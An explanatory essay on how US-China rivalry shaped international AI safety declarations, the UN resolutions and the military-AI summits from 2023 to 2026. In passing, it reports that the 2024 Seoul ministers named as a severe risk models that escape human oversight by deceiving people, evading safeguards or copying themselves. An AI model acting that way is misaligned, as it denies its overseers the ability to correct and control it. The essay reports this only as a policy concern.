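# How great-power rivalry has affected international cooperation on AI safety since 2024

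## Joint AI safety commitments before 2025

Since 2023, governments have made a series of joint commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. In a joint commitment, several states or companies promise in one text to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Most of these commitments concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments have made most of them at summits, which were held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with another due in Geneva in June 2027. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, are rivals in trade, technology and military power. It is unclear how far this rivalry has changed states' willingness to join such commitments, or whether commitments made at summits can last. In roughly the first year of the summits, the two countries still endorsed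 some of the same texts.

### Why states make joint promises

The plainest reason for states to cooperate on AI safety is that harm from AI crosses borders. A model trained in one country may have users in a hundred others within days, and someone who uses it to help attack a power grid may live far from both the grid and the company that trained the model. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, describes many of the risks as "inherently international in nature" and concludes that states should therefore deal with them together.

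Governments also had a more awkward reason to act jointly, which they left unwritten: safety takes time and money, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. If one government makes its companies test each new model for months before release, while companies abroad release theirs at once, only its own companies are delayed, but every country shares the benefit. If its leaders also believe that economic or military strength will depend on AI, they may see the delay itself as dangerous. Every state might then prefer that all states be careful, yet refuse to go first. A joint promise offers a way out if each party believes the others will keep it. That is easier to believe with verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others are keeping their promises.

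### Declarations and treaties

States can make commitments to one another with or without legal force. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state normally signs a treaty and then ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament, and is legally answerable to the other parties if it breaks the agreement. A political declaration is not legally binding. A state endorses one by having its name listed under the text, without ratifying it, and a later government can abandon it without formally withdrawing. A state that ignores a declaration risks only embarrassment, which deters some governments more than others.

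The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from the second summit, refers to each state's "obligations" when it mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans a class of weapons and provides for inspections. On AI, the ministers wrote only that they "plan to" share methods and "aim towards" compatible ones. The commitments made at Bletchley Park and Seoul gave no government the means to inspect another country's laboratories.

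An advantage of a declaration is that countries can easily join it. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the British government recorded this in a single line below the list of countries. But a long list of names is less impressive than it looks, because a government can add its own without changing anything it does at home.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

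Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the summit's Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and most of the larger European states. The agreement was multilateral, but it involved far fewer countries than belong to the United Nations.

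The Bletchley Declaration identified two ways that frontier AI models, the most capable ones, could cause serious damage: people might misuse them deliberately, or developers might fail to control models whose behaviour departs from what humans intended (the alignment problem). It expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. Its best-known sentence warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models' most significant capabilities. The declaration also acknowledged that nobody fully understands those capabilities, which makes the risks hard to predict.

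It was a real achievement for two rival powers to accept that wording. The commitments themselves were modest enough that a government intending to do very little could endorse them in good conscience. The governments agreed to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, to develop their own policies according to the risk while working together "as appropriate", to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and to meet again in 2024. They set no level of danger at which anyone had to stop, and only the next meeting had a date. They assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" to the developers of frontier models and encouraged them to test their systems and be open about their plans. They also recognised that national approaches might differ and that regulation should favour innovation.

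China's role at the summit was also less clear than the list of names suggests. Its delegates took part on the first day, but on the second, Britain held a smaller meeting of ministers from what it called "like-minded" countries, did not list China among them, and declined to say why. The Japan Times (2023) reported two days later that, according to China's science ministry, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. China was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph.

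### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where the division between an inner and an outer circle became formal. On the first day, which was for leaders, the European Union and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. Diplomats call such cooperation within a small chosen group minilateral. China could not endorse the declaration at the leaders' meeting because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as the Washington research institute CSIS noted in *The AI Seoul Summit*.

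In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. They also committed to protecting "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration and that Beijing would have found hard to endorse. They attached a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which was much more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers named two capabilities that could pose "severe" risks. The first is the ability to give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without explicit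 human approval. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The British government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

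China did not endorse the statement, although its officials attended. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments that attended the ministers' sessions but not among those that adopted the text. The UK government also recorded that China took part in person and joined the day's discussions on safety, and said it looked forward to China's further participation.

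Neither government explained why China's name was missing from the ministers' statement. The phrase about democratic values cannot be the reason, because it appears only in the leaders' declaration. China may have objected to the language on thresholds and outside evaluation, or it may have been unwilling to endorse a process whose hosts had excluded it from the first day. These explanations point to different remedies, and the public record of the summit does not show which is right. Nor is every absence a political message. Between the summits the total went from 28 countries to 27, as Brazil and Ireland dropped off the list along with China, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. Ireland's absence, at least, presumably had nothing to do with great-power rivalry.

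On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models before the French summit began. Infosecurity Magazine, in *AI Seoul Summit*, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, together with firms from Europe, the Gulf and Asia. One was the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, although the Chinese government stayed out of an international safety promise made the next day. By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to the list on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

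### AI safety institutes

The Seoul texts assigned much of the practical work to AI safety institutes, a new kind of government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Institute staff typically get access to a model, sometimes before its release, and test how it could be misused. For example, they might check whether it can help a novice write malicious software, or whether its refusals hold up against a determined user. The institutes generally advise and report, while others decide whether a product may go on sale. Britain and the United States both announced institutes at Bletchley Park. *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023) says the American one was set up "to evaluate the most advanced AI models". Japan launched its institute in February 2024. Institutes can compare their findings only if their tests are alike, so the ministers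 in Seoul planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines together. Some of the institutes have since changed their names.

The United States wanted to join the AI safety institutes into an international network and planned a first meeting in San Francisco later in 2024, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. China was not part of this arrangement and had endorsed neither of the Seoul texts in which governments set out the cooperation. Its absence was more than symbolic, because the institutes were where officials would work with AI models and learn from one another how to test them.

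### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China each sponsored a resolution on AI at the United Nations in 2024. The resolutions are recommendations and, like the summit declarations, do not bind states.

The US-led General Assembly resolution came first. The US representative told the Assembly that her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text, as the United Nations recorded in *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors when it appeared on 11 March, and China was not among them. When the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, China and 122 other countries had joined the United States as co-sponsors, as DW reported in *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*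 (2024). The Assembly encouraged states to have AI systems tested and their risks reduced before deployment, and to make it possible for users and outsiders to report faults and incidents afterwards. It also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. A large part of the text concerns how poorer countries might obtain the skills, infrastructure and money to use AI.

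China's own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), dealt only with that last subject. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 July. It asked richer states to help poorer ones with training, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology on agreed terms. This time the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors, as Razdan reported in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its part.

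This mutual support is good evidence that neither power objected to the other's text, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about the danger. The Chinese-sponsored resolution refers to risk only in general terms and contains no warning of catastrophe like the one made at Bletchley Park. Both resolutions also cover only civilian uses, leaving out the military applications that rivals have most reason to fear from each other.

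China and the United States were at odds over technology even on the day of the second vote. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that Fu, speaking to the press after the vote, criticized a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He said the rule would "divide the world" in its standards and in its rules for governing AI. He also cited the call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in the resolution, which the United States had co-sponsored, and said he did not think American policy was fostering one.

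Before 2025, governments found it easier to get both the United States and China to endorse a text if it was general. All 193 UN members accepted two resolutions that called for little action on frontier AI, while the 27 countries that addressed thresholds and self-copying models did so without China. Only the Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm and had both powers' endorsement, but its only plans for acting on the warning were research, national policies and another meeting.

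### The change of setting after 2024

Donald Trump's new US administration took office in January 2025. The United States and China fought a trade war that year and reached a truce in the autumn. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the earlier meetings had extended the truce to 10 January 2027 and produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. It also reported that the two sides still disagreed over export controls, which legally limit sales of goods such as advanced AI chips abroad. In Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua called a relationship of "strategic stability" in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.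 relations* (2026).

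## What states endorsed at the summits of 2025 and 2026

The United States did not endorse the joint statement at the third AI summit, held in Paris three weeks after its new administration took office. A year later, in New Delhi, it endorsed a joint declaration alongside China and 88 other states. That declaration had more than three times as many endorsing states as the one from Bletchley Park, but it does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In contrast, the texts from summits on military AI became more detailed over the same years, and by 2026 neither the United States nor China would endorse one.

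### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers had dropped the word "safety" from the title and invited far more people. Participants came from over 100 countries and included governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the resulting statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, listing 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Other counts of signatories are slightly higher: *France's AI Action Summit* (CSIS) gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* (HCAMag) gives 64. Some governments may have added their names after the first lists came out, as New Zealand had done with the Bletchley Declaration.

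Most of the Paris statement concerns who will benefit from AI. The governments set six priorities: wider access, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. A group of founding members launched a platform to help public-interest AI projects with data, computing power, auditing and finance. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to two new United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel.

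The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph near the end. In it the governments praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on one kind of risk, to "information integrity" (roughly, the spread of false or manipulated content). They wrote nothing about biological weapons or models that escape human oversight. The statement also doesn't mention thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had hoped nine months earlier to have proposals on them ready by the French summit.

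### Two refusals

A British government spokesperson immediately said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". A spokesman for the prime minister denied that Britain was following Washington, as many people suspected, telling reporters that "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated the government's reasons in July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the refusal. She pointed out that Britain had joined other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

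Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He had a point, but the government was objecting to what the statement left out. The statement omits national security, and the participants offered little on governance beyond "a global reflection". The UK had hosted the first summit because it feared dangerous models, so it could reasonably find this weak. But that may not be a good reason to stay out, since endorsing a weak text does not stop a government from seeking a stronger one.

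Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately say why it had stayed out of the statement, and Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that it declined to give its reasons. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from RUSI, a defence research institute in London, treats the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. The statement does refer to gender equality, linguistic diversity and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" in his summit speech, as DW (2025) reported, although the statement would not have required any government to regulate.

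The British and American refusals had little in common, although newspapers reported them together. Britain said it wanted more on security. If the reports about the United States are right, it objected to the language on other subjects and to the attention given to international bodies, and adding more on safety would not have won its support.

RUSI also noted that several other countries from the Bletchley process had refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Canadian list. It is unclear whether they objected to anything. The first three endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, so their absence from the list may not have been significant.

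### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was larger again, with about 118 countries taking part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Reports disagree on how many endorsed the declaration because the number changed several times. On 21 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, as reported in the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to Sambad English's *91 countries, global bodies endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By 31 May the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had reached 92: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

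The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the Indian summit, the first in this series to have both countries' endorsement since Bletchley Park. Russia, which had endorsed neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text, also endorsed it, as did Ukraine, Israel and Iran. States with such serious disputes can endorse the same text only if it avoids everything they disagree about, and the Indian hosts drafted the declaration to do that.

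The declaration has seven pillars, which the hosts called chakras:

- training and skills
- access to AI for people who might otherwise go without it
- trustworthy systems
- energy efficiency
- scientific research
- wider access to AI resources, such as computing infrastructure
- economic growth and social good

Under each pillar the governments referred to one or more voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. They did not promise to fund or join any of them. In most cases they wrote only that they "take note of" the project, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges something without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. The headline of AFP's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026)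 is fair, although no earlier summit in the series had produced binding steps either. The governments at Bletchley Park, however, had at least set themselves an agenda for research and national policy on dangerous models.

Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the pillar closest to safety, the governments agreed that security matters, that it "remains important" to understand it better, and that technical solutions, voluntary industry measures and suitable policies all have a place. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practices. This could be useful to a country with few specialists, which might otherwise have to develop its own tests. But the governments did not say which dangers the tools should detect, or who should use them before a model is released.

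Organisations also made voluntary commitments alongside the declaration. In one, they said they would work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for languages and cultures that existing tests neglect, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Such benchmarks are useful because a model that works well in English may perform poorly in Odia or Hausa. This New Delhi commitment is mainly about whether AI works for more people, which is a different purpose from that of the risk frameworks 16 companies promised in Seoul in 2024.

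India set out to write about development, and for many of the governments present, affordable access to AI was more pressing than the control of models that only a few countries could build. It would therefore be a little unfair to treat the declaration only as a weakened safety text. Even so, the summit series had begun with safety, and by this summit the subject had almost disappeared.

Diplomats had settled nearly all of the declaration's wording before leaders arrived in New Delhi, so governments had little left to decide except whether to endorse it. A revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) on 10 February matches the final text almost word for word, with a space left for the number of countries.

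The New Delhi text also omits language that the United States had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not contain the words "inclusive", "diversity", "gender" or "governance", and it includes an added phrase about respecting national sovereignty. These changes make the American endorsement less surprising. The British endorsement is harder to reconcile with the government's explanation for staying out in Paris, which was that the statement contained too little about global governance and national security. The New Delhi text contains even less about both. Either the government had lowered its standard during the year, or the reasons it gave in 2025 were incomplete.

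### The three texts side by side

The table quotes the texts as published by the UK government, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 states and the EU at the summit | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 states, the EU and one UN agency by 31 May 2026 |
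| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No severe risk; only "the risks of AI to information integrity" | No risk named; only "the potential security aspects" |
| Testing | "systems for safety testing" and evaluations | No mention; only "the work on AI transparency" | No duty to test; a shared store of "tools, benchmarks and best practices" |
| Duties | Frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | No new duty; "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" | No duty; "industry-led voluntary measures" |

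The largest cuts to the summits' safety language came between Bletchley Park and Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 omitted the earlier warning of catastrophe, the call for safety testing and the special responsibility of frontier developers. It still referred to the earlier summits, where those ideas could be found, but the governments in New Delhi removed that reference a year later.

The table does not show how the texts differ on other subjects. The Paris statement is more practical than the Bletchley Declaration about energy and jobs, but it has less about dangerous models.

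### The military summits

Governments discussed military uses of AI at a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

The first took place in The Hague in 2023 and ended with REAIM's Call to Action (2023), a modest text of 25 points. The participants admitted that they could not foresee all the effects of military AI. They invited states to write national strategies for using it responsibly and promised to work to keep humans responsible for decisions. They also recognized that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may do harm by accident if it adopts AI too early, without enough testing. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the text. The United States and China were among them.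 Courthouse News reported that twenty countries at the meeting had not yet joined.

The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024. Representatives of 96 countries attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states endorsed the resulting "Blueprint for Action". The United States was among them, but China was not, as Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

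The Blueprint, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), went further than the Call to Action in several places. The governments wrote that AI might contribute to an arms race, miscalculation, or a lower threshold for conflict. They wanted to stop AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction, and called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. They listed legal reviews, strict testing and national oversight among the measures to develop.

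It is unclear which part of this troubled Beijing. It may have been the clause on nuclear weapons, or the call for controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, which a Chinese official might have read as support for American export controls.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, two weeks before the meeting in New Delhi. The outcome was the Pathways to Action, from REAIM (2026), the most detailed text of the three. In it the participants recommended that states:

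- assess the risks of AI-enabled systems before using them, and update those assessments as the systems change
- test each system for particular uses and record which uses those are
- keep audit trails, with a way to report incidents and learn from them
- set out clear chains of command, so that a particular person is responsible for each operation
- consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, to prevent unintended escalation

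They named loss of control among the risks and warned that capabilities, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", might advance faster than methods for checking them. These terms mean systems that would match or far exceed human abilities across most tasks. No declaration from the civilian summits of 2025 and 2026 contains a warning nearly as explicit. However, the document is not legally binding, and the participants only "invited" states to take these steps, often just to "consider" or "encourage" them.

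Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration on the day, and neither the United States nor China did, as Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 states on 26 February, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) had 45 by 5 July. The declaration was the first text in the series that neither power had endorsed. Waldersee also wrote that China had not endorsed the earlier texts from The Hague and Seoul, but this appears to be wrong about The Hague, since Lee, Courthouse News and RSIS all record that China endorsed the Call to Action.

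People at the summit offered two explanations for the fall. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who had advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates said instead that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate over any joint text. RSIS likewise pointed to transatlantic disputes, including one over the possible American annexation of Greenland, and added that the organisers had lost momentum by postponing the summit from the second half of 2025.

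The Spanish list gives the delegates' account some support. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American military protection, are all missing from it, although all four endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States. This evidence is only suggestive, because a government can leave its name off for several reasons, or without much thought. Britain, Germany and South Korea also rely on their alliances with Washington, but they endorsed the Spanish text even though the United States did not.

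Some observers blamed a third cause, the UN General Assembly's work on military AI, which might have given states a reason to take the matter there. RSIS rejected this because the Netherlands and South Korea had themselves sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on the subject and meant them to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries.

The A Coruña text is weaker on nuclear weapons than its Seoul predecessor because it drops the clause on human control and does not mention nuclear weapons at all. An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. RSIS found the omission of this recommendation unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk. Even with the subject left out, China did not resume endorsing the summit texts,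 and the United States stopped doing so.

### Whether endorsements grew as safety content shrank

At the civilian summits, the number of endorsing states grew from 28 at Bletchley Park to 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi, while governments wrote less and less about dangerous models. At the military summits, governments asked for more in 2026 than in 2024, and the number of endorsing states fell from 61 to 45.

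February 2026 offers the closest thing to a fair comparison. Within about two weeks, the United States and China both declined to endorse a detailed text in A Coruña and both endorsed a general one in New Delhi. Relations between them can hardly have changed much in that time, so the different outcomes must be due mostly to the texts. It is less clear whether the level of detail or the subject mattered, because the A Coruña text also dealt with armed forces, and a government might refuse even a vague promise about its weapons.

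The growth of the civilian lists is also less impressive because it came partly from later hosts inviting more states. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of "the countries represented", so every state at that summit endorsed it. About three quarters of the states at the New Delhi summit endorsed its statement. In Paris, 58 states endorsed the statement at a summit with participants from over 100 countries, although some of those countries were probably represented only by people from companies or universities. The later hosts may also have written more general texts because they expected a larger and more varied audience.

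Paris is the clearest exception to the tendency of governments to endorse a text more readily the less it asked of them on safety. The United States and Britain had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but refused the weaker Paris statement, Britain on the ground that it was too weak. The REAIM summit in Seoul is a smaller exception. Its Blueprint asked more of states than the Call to Action from The Hague had, and about as many states endorsed it, or more. (Estimates for The Hague range from just over 50 to around 60.) But China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, did not endorse the Blueprint, so the later text had less great-power support.

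The pattern fits China's choices better than America's. China endorsed the general texts in Paris and New Delhi but not the three more demanding ones, two from the Seoul summits of 2024 and one from A Coruña. Only its endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration fits poorly, and that text asked for little action. The United States endorsed both demanding texts from Seoul, then refused the mild one in Paris within weeks of a change of president. Who was president seems to have affected American decisions at least as much as what the texts contained.

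Twenty-two states, including New Zealand, which joined late, endorsed all three texts from Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. Among them are China, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and most of the larger members of the European Union. The United States and Britain, which did much to start the summits, did not endorse all three.

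## The US government's case against global AI governance

The United States gave no detailed reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement, but its officials have explained their wider policy at length. They oppose global governance of AI, meaning rules or oversight by international bodies. Vice President JD Vance made an early version of this case at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the administration developed it in its AI Action Plan that July. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented it to the UN Security Council in September 2025 and at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

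These officials believe that the country that leads in AI will also lead in economic and military power. They think international rules would slow the leader more than its rivals, and that authoritarian states could steer the bodies that write the rules. They therefore want each country to make its own rules, sector by sector, and America's allies to build on American technology.

### AI leadership and national power

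The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* starts from the belief that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. CNAS, a Washington research institute, reprinted the plan's opening lines with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). According to those lines, the country with the largest AI ecosystem (roughly, its chips, models, companies and users) will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Technical standards are shared specifications that let products from different makers work together, so if most countries build on American chips and models, other manufacturers must make their products compatible with them. The sales also help pay for the next generation.

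The administration says the United States is well ahead in AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. He also said that a billion people used the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States.

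Many governments that want international rules accept this first premise. Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president, told the Security Council that AI was becoming a key factor in national power, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He concluded that states should cooperate while competing for their own interests. The disagreement is therefore about how international rules would affect the leading country and who would control them.

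### The cost of international rules

"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," JD Vance said at the Paris AI Summit (The Washington Times, 2025). According to a transcript of the speech (lmmx, 2025), he argued that restricting AI so early would paralyse a promising technology and protect the companies already on top. When a large company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. His examples of costly rules were European, including the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. He said small firms must pay to comply with it or risk large fines, and that some have blocked European users to avoid the problem.

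Vance was open to some international rules, asking for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI and do not strangle it. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed this as an opening to Europe. According to KRDO, Vance also said that his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Kratsios was blunter seven months later, telling the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In New Delhi he compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades. He argued that attention to "speculative risks" entrenches large companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

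These arguments don't quite show that rules would slow the United States more than China, and neither man made that comparison in these speeches. A supporter could argue that a global rule on the most capable models would weigh heavily on American companies because they build many of those models. American companies that follow the rule may also lose ground to foreign ones that secretly break it. That risk is a serious argument against rules without verification, but a much weaker one if each side can check the other's compliance.

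### Chinese influence in international bodies

The Action Plan includes a measure to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the passage under this heading. In it, the administration supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complains that too many existing efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, promoted vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas that conflict with American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

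The last complaint, about technical standards, is the most specific. A company that helps write a standard can get its own product's features into it, and other countries may then buy equipment built to that design. A government that wants to watch its citizens has an interest in what facial recognition systems can do by default. Vance gave a related warning in Paris, saying that cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian states would leave the buyer's information infrastructure under a foreign government's influence.

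Kratsios also told the Security Council that excessive regulation encourages centralisation, and so raises the danger that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", a concern that has little to do with China. On this view, even a well-run global authority would be dangerous because it would concentrate control over a powerful technology.

### National rules and American technology

"AI governance must focus on the particular needs and interests of particular people," Kratsios said in New Delhi, "and so it must be local." At home, he preferred to update existing rules for each use of AI, so that a medical regulator would judge a diagnostic tool and a transport regulator would judge a self-driving lorry. Kratsios said this gives companies confidence that future rules will resemble current ones. He also accepted that the public will not trust AI without safeguards, and listed protection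 for children, workers and intellectual property among the aims of a national framework.

He offered other countries what he called "real AI sovereignty". He argued that no country can build everything itself, so each should buy the best available components, which in his view were American. Each country would run them on its own territory while developing its own companies.

### The export programme

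The administration wants to sell American AI technology to allies as an alternative to shared rules. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on exporting the American "AI technology stack", the set of layers an AI service needs, as CSET recorded. The Commerce Department asks companies to form consortia that can supply the whole stack, and *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report by the Chinese technology site ITHome, lists the five layers as hardware, data systems, models, security measures, and industry-specific applications.

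Companies could apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026, and the department received 78 applications. On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reported. The chosen groups receive priority when they apply for export licences, easier access to federal finance, and help from American officials in finding foreign buyers, but they have not won any export contracts. From 30 November, other companies could also form a consortium for a single deal without supplying every layer.

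In New Delhi, Kratsios announced further support for buyers of American AI. The Export-Import Bank and several other agencies were starting programmes to help developing countries pay for it, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help them use it. A separate initiative would bring companies from partner countries into the American AI stack.

The export programme is a form of international cooperation, but unlike a summit declaration, it consists of separate deals in which the United States and each buyer exchange goods, finance and expertise. A country with no data centre may gain more from such a deal than from another statement of principles. But neither the buyer nor the seller promises anything about how frontier AI should be developed. The programme could still benefit safety indirectly by spreading American security practices along with the products.

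Critics doubt that the buyers will be as independent as Kratsios promised. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that governments that want more control can use openly released Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes the American plan as an attempt to create dependence, with pressure on allies to follow American export restrictions. Kratsios answered that American companies would build the infrastructure but the buying country would own it ("They build it; it's yours").

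That answer is less reassuring because of a rule the Commerce Department issued on the day of the November announcement. The rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Washington was trying to stop chips and computing power from reaching China through those countries, and may have had good reason, but a government in Jakarta or Brasília could still conclude that its supply of American chips depends on American consent.

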